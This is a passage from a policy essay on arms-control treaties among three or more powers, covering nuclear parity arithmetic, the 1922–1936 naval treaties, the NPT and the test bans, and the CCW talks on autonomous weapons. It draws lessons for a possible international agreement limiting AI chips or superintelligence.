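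| 80% | 2,480 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 5,580 | 9,000 |
| 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

If China's arsenal grew from 620 to 1,000 warheads, the minimum at 80% would rise above the current American stockpile. A growing third power can therefore block deep cuts by the other two long before its arsenal matches theirs.

The United States now has 74% as many warheads as Russia and China combined. If the United States and Russia each came down to 1,700, a cut of 2,000 for the United States, and China stopped at 620, the figure would be 73%. On this measure, the concession that Trump mentioned would hardly weaken the United States, provided Russia cut even more.

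If all three countries demand an arsenal of at least a given fraction of the other two's combined total, the highest fraction they can all have is half, which Fu's offer of equal arsenals would give them. With n countries the highest fraction is 1/(n − 1), or a quarter for five. An equal ceiling set far above China's present force would be easier for Beijing to accept, but China could then build up to it, leaving the United States facing Russian and Chinese arsenals that together were twice the size of its own.

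A ban avoids the problem, because when every party has zero, each has as many as the other two combined. The INF Treaty needed no ratio, and a worldwide version wouldn't have needed one either. Similarly, states could argue indefinitely over each country's share of the world's AI chips, but a ban on superintelligence would set the same limit of zero for everyone. However, a ban is riskier if cheating is possible, since a single hidden system could matter enormously.

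Governments also don't have to think in ratios. A state that wants only enough warheads to retaliate after an attack can base them on submarines that its rivals can't find, so the number it needs depends little on how many rivals it has. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States didn't need to outnumber its competitors combined in order to deter them. The Trump administration's argument for including China doesn't depend on a demand for combined parity either. The impossible case is therefore no government's official position, though negotiations could end up there.

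### What ended the two-party limits

The number of nuclear-armed states can't explain the breakdown by itself. Counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, there were already six when the two superpowers signed SALT I in 1972, and there were nine when the United States and Russia extended New START in 2021. What changed was the size of China's arsenal, which according to Rubio grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 now. Washington had seen China as a small outsider but came to see it as an obstacle to agreement.

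China's refusal to negotiate has more to do with the inequality between arsenals than with the number of parties, and it has a two-party precedent. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer, rejected the freeze and accepted limits only after building up its missile force. If China behaves the same way, it may negotiate seriously once it has many more weapons, although its silence in Shenzhen about prior cuts suggests that it might negotiate sooner.

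Accusations of cheating also directly damaged the treaties between Washington and Moscow. DiNanno's complaints include thousands of shorter-range weapons that Moscow had promised to cut in the early 1990s. When the US Senate approved New START, it asked for a follow-on agreement on these weapons. No administration secured one in the following 15 years, although the US had only Russia to negotiate with.

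Poor relations have stopped US two-party talks with both Russia and China. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting with American officials, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. After Shenzhen, Ryabkov ruled out formal two-party or three-party talks for now, so dropping China from the agenda would not be enough to bring Russia back.

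Arms control was difficult even between two parties. The American and Soviet leaders signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. START I took nine years to negotiate, and START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, saying that it prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states". None of these had an arsenal close to the Soviet Union's or had been invited to sign the treaty.

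Talks among the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed have done no better. Their formal dialogue, which began in 2010, has produced no tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The association recommends that the five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would require less of China than a three-party treaty, but it would also fix China's arsenal at about a sixth of the American one.

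Because China's build-up, the Russian violations and the war in Ukraine overlapped, nobody can say how much of the breakdown a third power would have caused alone. The three powers have never negotiated over actual limits, so there is no direct evidence of how hard such bargaining would be. The clearest sign of a third power's effect is that the United States turned down Russia's offer of a one-year continuation and named China as a main reason.

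## Five parties: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922, fifty years before the first nuclear limits, five rival powers signed a treaty in Washington to limit their largest warships. The parties were the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. After signing it, the same governments also tried to limit smaller ships but had much less success, even when fewer of them took part.

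### The American offer

Larger conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had failed to limit arms and only passed resolutions recommending further study. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, recalled these failures when he opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921, in a speech published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). He said that President Warren Harding would have liked to invite every power but had chosen five that "control in the main the armament of the world". Germany, which had opposed any discussion of disarmament in 1907, was no longer among them. Its crews had scuttled their fleet in 1919, which removed the most obvious potential obstacle to an agreement.

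Hughes's opening plan listed the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the United States, Britain and Japan would each give up, and left France and Italy for later.

| | New ships to cancel | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, so the offer was expensive. Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun, and none of the three would start a new capital ship for ten years.

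Hughes avoided a long argument about what each country needed by starting from existing fleets. The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hughes kept the Board's ratio of 5:5:3 but halved the tonnage.

### Making the ratios acceptable

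The final totals, which governed the replacement of old ships, appear in the World and Japan Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922).

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
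| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the last two figures are closer to 1.67. The totals were slightly higher than Hughes proposed because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship he wanted scrapped. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two.

These totals could satisfy several demands at once. Between the wars, Britain wanted to match Japan and the strongest European navy combined, as Hall (1982) explains in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. Japan and France together had 490,000 tons, less than Britain's 525,000. The United States wanted to match Britain, but its General Board also wanted to match Britain and Japan combined if their alliance of 1902 continued. The Board's demand would have created the same problem as three-way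 nuclear parity, because if Britain also insisted on matching the United States, Japan could have had no capital ships.

In December 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and France removed this difficulty by signing a separate treaty on the Pacific. It replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance, so the Americans had less reason to count the British and Japanese fleets together.

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. To make this acceptable, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii or Singapore. Hall writes that it kept Britain and the United States from developing operating bases within 3,000 miles of Japan. Japan could therefore expect its smaller fleet to be the stronger one near home.

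The negotiators also varied the number of parties by subject. Four powers signed the Pacific agreement, five signed the naval treaty and nine signed a treaty on China. The freeze on bases bound only three of the five naval powers. A state with no battleships could have a say on China without being able to block the naval limits.

The treaty also constrained countries that had not signed it. The parties' shipyards could not build warships above the treaty's size and gun limits for other countries, and no party could sell or give its own warships to a foreign navy. A country without large shipyards therefore had few ways to acquire a battleship bigger than the treaty allowed.

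### The ships left out

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller vessels. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with 60% of those amounts for Japan. The conference did not adopt these limits. France reluctantly accepted equality with Italy in capital ships but refused a low limit on submarines, and Britain would not limit the ships it needed to hunt submarines. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build.

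French ministers gave their reasons at a later conference, in 1930. Hall reports that they called the submarine the cheapest means of defence and a weaker navy's only protection against a long blockade. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, after German ones had brought it close to defeat in the First World War.

The five powers reached a treaty they could all sign by leaving out most kinds of ship. Navies then competed in building those ships. Designers made cruisers as large as the 10,000-ton limit allowed, and sailors came to call them "Washington" cruisers.

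### Geneva and London

President Calvin Coolidge invited the five powers to Geneva in 1927 to limit these smaller ships. France and Italy declined to negotiate, and the other three talked from 20 June to 4 August without reaching agreement. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect trade across its empire. The United States, with fewer overseas bases, wanted larger cruisers with bigger guns and a total equal to Britain's. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause of failure as the Americans not winning concessions from Britain on cruisers. Reducing the talks from five powers to three didn't help, because the dispute was between Britain and the United States, which both took part.

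The same three powers settled the dispute in London in 1930. Hall gives much of the credit to the trust that President Herbert Hoover and British Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had built in 1929. Governments had also concluded from the Geneva conference that naval experts should advise rather than negotiate. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divided cruisers into two classes by the size of their guns.

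| | Large-gun cruisers (tons) | Small-gun cruisers (tons) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

The United States could give up any of its last three large-gun cruisers, of about 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of small-gun cruisers for each one. If it exchanged all three, its total would rise to 338,998 tons, two tons below Britain's. The Americans could therefore have more large guns or nearly equal tonnage, and both governments could describe the result as parity.

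The timing of American construction helped to satisfy Japan, which got only 60% of the American tonnage in large-gun cruisers. The United States agreed not to complete its sixteenth such ship before 1936, or its last two before the treaty expired, so it would have no more than 15 to Japan's 12 for most of the treaty's life. Japan also got about 70% of the American tonnage in small-gun cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

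France and Italy could not agree on these ships. Italy would accept any total, however low, as long as it equalled France's, while France insisted on at least 240,000 tons more than Italy. France might have accepted a smaller fleet in return for a security guarantee, but Hoover refused to give one. He told a British diplomat that the American public would rather spend $500 million matching a larger British fleet than let its policy depend on France's.

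The conference therefore split the treaty. All five powers signed the parts that set rules for submarine warfare and postponed new battleships until after 1936, with some exceptions for France and Italy. Only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted Part III, which limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The negotiators went ahead without France and Italy so that the limits would cover most ships, whereas in 1922 they had given up limits on most ships to keep France in.

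Even with three powers, the London treaty needed nine ratifications, because India and each of the self-governing dominions of the British Commonwealth also had to ratify it. It took effect on 1 January 1931, the day after the Irish Free State gave the last ratification.

### A clause for outsiders

France and Italy were not bound by Part III, and Britain would not accept fixed limits while they could build freely nearby. Frank Kellogg, then US Secretary of State, had written in 1927 that the size of Britain's cruiser and destroyer force would always depend partly on the French and Italian navies.

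The solution was Article 21, which contemporaries called the "escalator clause". If a party to Part III believed that new construction by an outsider had materially affected its security, it could exceed its limit after telling the other two which ships it wanted to add and why. The others could then make proportionate increases in the same category. No party needed permission, as Winston Churchill pointed out in the House of Commons in May 1936 (Hansard, 1936). Under the Washington treaty, a party whose security was affected by a change of circumstances could only call a conference to reconsider the terms.

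In July 1936, less than six months before the limits expired, Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The United States followed "very reluctantly" with the same amount, as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported. A proportionate increase on Japan's limit of 105,500 tons was about 28,000 tons. Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*, a newspaper report from the time.

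Britain had named a category other than submarines, but Robert Craigie, the British diplomat who handled naval talks, did not find the practical effects very alarming. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reported his view to Washington. That December the British government announced that it would also use the clause to keep five old cruisers. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty cited the worsening international situation and did not name ships of any country outside the treaty. By then the parties were treating the clause as a general means of keeping ships they no longer wanted to scrap.

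The clause let three powers reach a deal without waiting for five, and it gave a threatened party an alternative to leaving the treaty. But shipbuilding by one outsider could now raise the limits for all three. If France had built more destroyers, Britain could have built more in response, and the United States and Japan could then have done the same even though the French fleet didn't threaten them. Hall writes that Britain held back from using the clause against French and Italian building because it feared upsetting the balance among the three powers.

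A cap on AI training runs could include a similar clause, which would be suitable if an outsider were slowly gaining an economic or military advantage. It would be a poor response to an outsider whose system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, because raising the cap would let the parties build equally dangerous systems.

### Japan leaves

Many Japanese officers and nationalists resented the lower ratio from the start, and the London treaty made the division within Japan much worse. The cabinet accepted the terms without the approval of the naval staff, whose chief, Kato Kanji, resigned in protest. Hall records that the government had to promise the navy more money to get the treaty ratified, and that civilians later lost control of the navy. A militarist government took power in 1932.

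Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality at the next London conference and walked out on 15 January 1936 when the others refused. Equality would have made Britain's old standard impossible to meet, because if Japan also had 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan and France together would have had 700,000. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not greatly alarmed, because they were convinced they could win an arms race.

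The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March. It limited the size of individual ships but not the size of fleets. Its 14-inch limit on battleship guns would apply only if all five Washington powers accepted it. This minimum participation rule let Japan block the limit even though it had refused to sign the treaty. Japan declined the limit in March 1937, and the United States then chose 16-inch guns (Hansard, 1937).

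Germany had also returned as a naval power. In 1935 it announced that it would build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, Bingham reported. At that proportion, Germany's capital ships would have exceeded France's Washington limit.

### What the sequence says about numbers

| Talks | Powers negotiating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, 1921–22 | 5 | Limits on capital ships and carriers |
| Geneva, 1927 | 3 | No agreement |
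| London, 1930 | 5 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines limited among 3 |
| France and Italy, 1930–31 | 2, with British mediation | Draft agreement collapsed |
| London, 1935–36 | 5, then 4 | 3 signed limits on ship size only |

The number of parties predicts these results badly. Five powers reached an agreement, three of them later failed to reach another, and the same three then succeeded. France and Italy failed to settle even a two-party agreement. They reached a draft in February 1931, but France backed away within weeks, after news of a planned customs union between Germany and Austria.

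The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of parties, because the talks covered different ships. In 1922 the fleets of capital ships were already close to the proposed ratio, while in 1927 Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser. Governments were also under financial pressure to agree in 1921 and 1930. The five-power agreement itself began as a bargain between three powers, and Hughes added two weaker navies afterwards.

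The number of parties had a clearer effect on what a deal could cover. The 1930 limits on smaller ships were possible only because two powers stayed out, and the other three then had to add an escape clause because of their absence. Hall concludes from the system's breakdown that arms limits are vulnerable when they leave out some countries and some weapons. But the decisive exit was by Japan, a founding member, and the others could not have prevented it by inviting more states.

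### Can chips take the place of tonnage?

The R Street Institute argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the naval treaty rewarded the country willing to leave, because the others had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Hall partly agrees, writing that after 1931 the limits restrained the Western powers more than Japan. But Hall notes that in 1930 only Japan was at or near its limits in every class of smaller ship. The United States could have built many more cruisers without breaking the treaty, so its weakness in that class was partly its own choice.

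R Street's second objection is that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It argues that the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and that an AI project that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that doesn't. Warships were unusually easy to limit because, as Hall points out, governments could measure and compare them, and they were hard to hide, build quickly or convert to another use. Even so, Japan cheated by declaring some cruisers at 10,000 tons that reportedly displaced about 3,000 more.

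One reply is that governments could count AI chips instead of models. Training a leading model takes enough chips to fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for the chips and monitor their use. This answers the objection for large projects, but a small stock of chips is much easier to hide than a battleship.

Chips also have civilian uses, and the same data centre can run permitted work one week and a forbidden training run the next. Hughes faced this problem with naval aircraft, and his plan set no limit on them because builders could readily adapt some commercial types for war. According to Hall, aviation became one of the most important developments in naval warfare between the wars.

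Tonnage also remained a fairly stable measure, since a capital ship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier. A chip count could go out of date much faster. If better software each year halved the number of chips needed for a given model, a model that took 100,000 chips when the treaty was signed would take 12,500 three years later. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each revision would give any party with a veto another chance to hold out for better terms.

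## Treaties written by a few and joined by many

A few governments can negotiate a treaty and then invite everyone else to sign it, which keeps the bargaining small even though the rules may eventually bind many states. Three nuclear treaties show that the outcome depends heavily on who writes the text and which states must ratify it.

| | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 |
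| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main rule | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | No new nuclear-armed states | No nuclear tests anywhere |
| Authors | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Mainly the United States and Soviet Union | A conference of about 60 states |
| Ratifications needed to take effect | The three authors | The United States, Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 44 named states |
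| Time from signing to taking effect | 2 months | 20 months | Not in effect after 30 years |
| Ratified or joined by | About 125 states | About 190 | Nearly 180 |

### The Partial Test Ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes from a distance. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That July the three countries dropped underground tests from the talks and agreed in Moscow, in eleven days, to ban all other tests. Each country could detect those tests from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

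France and China refused to join because both were building arsenals and wanted to test them. President John F. Kennedy offered to discuss giving France technical help that would make tests above ground unnecessary, but Charles de Gaulle declined. China called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

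Their tests didn't defeat the treaty's purpose. Radioactive fallout adds up from one test to the next, so the world gained a great deal when the countries that had tested most moved their tests underground. The founders also gave up little, since they could keep developing weapons with underground tests. An AI treaty could work despite outsiders only if no single developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

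The three founders kept control of the text, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three founders. At a conference in January 1991, a group of other parties proposed extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and the treaty stayed as it was.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its side deals

The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT, and in August 1967 they presented it with identical drafts. The other members could not veto the treaty, but the superpowers wanted the signatures of countries that could build a bomb, such as Sweden and West Germany. The final text therefore included concessions: a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of negotiations on disarmament, and a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide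 whether to extend the treaty.

The treaty needed ratification by the three named governments and any 40 other states, so no other state could delay it by refusing to ratify. It took effect in March 1970. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and France and China joined in 1992.

The treaty alone didn't persuade every state to join. An offer generous enough for the most reluctant state would give the others more than they needed to join, while a separate deal with each state would take a lot of negotiating. Verdier (2008) argued in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that founders do best by combining a general treaty with side deals and leaving out states that would demand too much.

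Suppose ten states want compensation for giving up nuclear weapons. The first wants 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 10. The founders value each state's compliance at 10 units, and negotiating each treaty or side deal costs them 2.5. The table compares three ways of getting the first seven states to comply.

| Method | Compensation | Negotiating costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One treaty offering 7 to everyone | 49 | 2.5 | 51.5 |
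| Seven side deals | 28 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| A treaty offering 3, topped up by four side deals | 31 | 12.5 | 43.5 |

The combination costs the founders the least. Adding an eighth state would cost 10.5, more than its compliance is worth, so the founders leave out the last three. In Verdier's model, the founders also threaten sanctions against states that don't join, which lowers the compensation the others demand.

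Mexico and Senegal were among the countries that joined quickly for what the treaty itself offered. South Korea needed more persuasion. It gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country.

Verdier also analysed when 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries with a defence guarantee from a superpower ratified at a 71% higher rate, while those with a long-running rivalry with another state ratified at a 41% lower rate. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were an exception and ratified more slowly than other countries. Many of the guarantees, including those to NATO members, were older than the NPT, so the figures do not show that the superpowers offered protection in exchange for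 ratification.

The number of countries that had already ratified made no noticeable difference to whether another country ratified. There was weak evidence that countries were more likely to ratify if their neighbours had, which makes sense if they feared a neighbour's bomb. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Swedish plans would depend on whether West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.

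Pressure on outsiders also seems to have mattered. The main exporters of nuclear fuel and equipment stopped coordinating their controls in the late 1970s and resumed in the early 1990s. Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified at about half the rate of other years. The end of the Cold War may explain part of the recovery, since it came at almost the same time as the exporters resumed coordination.

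Governments that control the supply of advanced chips could use them in a similar way, by selling only to parties to the agreement. But Verdier's model assumes that the founders know what each state would accept in return for joining, so it leaves out the problem of states keeping this secret. It also assumes that the founders act as one, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which of them provides what the other states are offered.

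### A treaty with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty lists 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so the list covered nearly every country that seemed able to build a bomb. India objected to being on the list and blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

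Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. Real decisions are not independent. One government's refusal can give another a reason, or an excuse, to refuse, as Russia's withdrawal shows.

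Even so, most countries have behaved as though the ban were in effect. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since then, the only known tests have been those by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network of about 300 stations detected all six North Korean tests. But states cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. The United States has accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny.

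It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996. All five had data from earlier tests and could rely increasingly on computer simulations. The norm is also under strain. Donald Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

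Barrett's argument about minimum participation rules fits this case, since the other states did not abandon the test ban when some refused to ratify it. But the largest nuclear powers had little need for more tests. Companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep training more powerful AI models, so an AI treaty that never took effect would probably restrain them less.

### Admitting members in sequence

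*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1998) gives a reason for starting with few members. In its model, members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them, and a change needs a two-thirds majority. If the states that want the strictest rules create the institution and admit others later, its rules tend to be stricter than if everyone had joined at the start.

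For example, eleven states might want a cap on the size of training runs. The first wants it set at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 11, with lower numbers being stricter. They start with no cap and tighten it one step at a time. If all eleven take part, each change needs eight votes, and the cap stops at 8 because only seven states want it lower. If the five strictest states begin alone, they need only four votes and can bring the cap down to 4. When the other six join, seven of the eleven members want a looser cap, but loosening it takes eight votes, so it stays at 4.

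The same eleven states therefore end up with a cap twice as strict by joining in sequence. But the six latecomers must be willing to join under rules tighter than they would like. Access to chips might persuade them. Otherwise the founders may have to wait until governments change their minds, and an outsider could build a dangerous system in the meantime.

Making a treaty hard to change can also keep a weak treaty from being strengthened. The Partial Test Ban had many more parties in 1991 than in 1963, and many of them wanted stricter terms, but two of the states that wrote it could still refuse them.

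### Whether breadth costs depth

Starting small is an advantage in this model only if every member has the same policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth can disappear if a treaty sets different limits for different states. A reluctant state can then accept a mild limit without weakening anyone else's.

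In one of Gilligan's examples, four states would each produce 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would produce 2. State 1 proposes the terms. The table gives each state's pollution.

| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

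Including state 5, the most reluctant state, reduces total pollution by more than a third compared with leaving it out. State 5 cuts its own pollution, which makes the treaty valuable enough to states 2, 3 and 4 that they accept deeper cuts. Only state 1 pollutes slightly more, because as the proposer it can keep some of the extra gains.

State 5 would still prefer to stay out and let the others cut. It joins because no state in the model cuts until every invited state has accepted. Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption is a limitation. Barrett's objection to minimum participation rules also applies, since the other four might go ahead without state 5.

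The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all others to acquire them, while the test bans impose the same rule on every party. An AI agreement could allow some countries more chips than others, much as the naval treaties allowed different tonnages. But a ban on superintelligence would have to be the same for all, so a reluctant state couldn't get a milder limit for itself. It might instead press for a narrower definition of what the ban covers, which would weaken the treaty for everyone.

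Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, including some very protectionist ones, and that nobody kept a country out for fear that it would hold back the rest. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* argues that a trade-off may appear later. Both the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade among their members most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more countries joined. Later members may also have differed from the founders in ways that made them benefit less, so adding members may not have caused the decline.

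### How numbers might shape the rules

If states choose rules to suit the problem they face, larger groups should choose different rules from smaller ones. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal proposed 16 conjectures about such choices, four of which concern the number of states involved. Other scholars examined the conjectures in a set of case studies, and Duffield, in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'* (2003), counted how often the studies took up each conjecture.

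| With more states involved | Proposed reason | Appearances in case studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agreement covers more issues | States with different interests can trade concessions | 0 |
| Central bodies do more of the work | Separate talks between many states cost too much | 2 |
| Each state has less control | Individual vetoes would cause paralysis | 1 |
| The rules are harder to adjust | Renegotiation is slower and more expensive | 1 |

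These four appearances are among the 37 that Duffield lists for all the conjectures. Duffield also complains that the studies measured the same concepts in different ways, and that some dealt with arrangements that barely fit the project's own definition of an institution. The conjectures may be right, but the case studies give little evidence either way.

The three nuclear treaties give these conjectures mixed support. Well over a hundred states have joined both the Partial Test Ban and the Comprehensive Test Ban, but the first has no organisation to monitor it and the second has a large one. A likelier reason for this difference than the number of parties is that underground tests, which only the Comprehensive Test Ban prohibits, are harder to detect. More states wrote the Comprehensive Test Ban than either of the other two treaties, yet it also let far more states block its entry into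 force, the opposite of what the third conjecture would suggest. A further conjecture from Koremenos and colleagues, that the states most important to an institution will get the most control, has better support, since the states that wrote the Partial Test Ban kept a veto over amendments.

They also distinguish the number of states that a problem involves, which designers must take as given, from the number that join an institution to deal with it, which is partly the designers' choice. Building on Snidal's work on relative gains, they conjecture that designers will admit more states when there is serious conflict over how to divide the gains. Verdier found the reverse in the NPT, where states with serious rivals were more likely to stay out. But the rivals in Verdier's study worry mainly about one neighbour, and admitting distant countries does little to reduce that fear.

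### Do outsiders refuse because others wrote the rules?

A government may see no reason to obey rules that others wrote for it, especially if those others exempted themselves. India has made this complaint about the NPT for decades, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". If the complaint is right, other governments would be inclined to reject an AI treaty drafted by the United States and China, most of all if it let those two countries keep systems that it denied to everyone else.

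The record of who joined the NPT gives this only limited support. India and Brazil had some say in the text as members of the Geneva committee but refused to sign it, while more than a hundred countries without a seat on the committee joined.

Security concerns explain the refusals better. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan linked its position to India's, and Israel had fought several wars with its neighbours. North Korea joined in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003, during a confrontation with the United States over its nuclear programme. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed out for more than two decades, then accepted the same text in the 1990s after their disputes with their neighbours had eased.

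The terms of the NPT did matter to India, however. The treaty recognises a state as nuclear-armed only if it had tested a weapon before 1967. This let China keep its bomb but required India to do without one, so India objected on security grounds as well as to the unequal treatment. An AI treaty that exempted the systems existing on a particular date would face the same difficulty, and a country just behind the leaders would have the most reason to refuse to join.

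Resentment has caused trouble among the NPT's parties more than it has kept countries from joining. Verdier notes that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm has been a sticking point at every review conference, but leaves the issue out of the model. The statistics include no measure of legitimacy, so they can't show how many countries signed reluctantly or cooperated less afterwards. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to accept the NPT generally stay out instead of joining and cheating, but Verdier lists Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea as parties that cheated.

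Other governments, frustrated with the nuclear powers, wrote their own treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its parties. It needed only 50 ratifications and took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. An AI treaty written by most of the world without the United States and China could take effect quickly and still leave the leading developers free to continue. A draft superintelligence agreement discussed later instead starts with a few powerful founders and invites other states to join.

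## Many parties: AI talks open to most of the world

The largest negotiations about limiting a use of AI concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to the treaty, most recently in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

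### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A review conference in December 2021 ended without binding controls. Amnesty International UK pointed to opposition from Russia and the United States, which were both investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

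In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a single draft. In September 2025, 42 countries said this draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

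The group finished on 5 September 2026, when all 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text was weaker than the draft that most of them had supported. Le Poidevin reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that position.

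According to Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day of the talks. That was nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The two countries removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that ethics play a part in their use, and that humans review targets chosen by AI before an attack.

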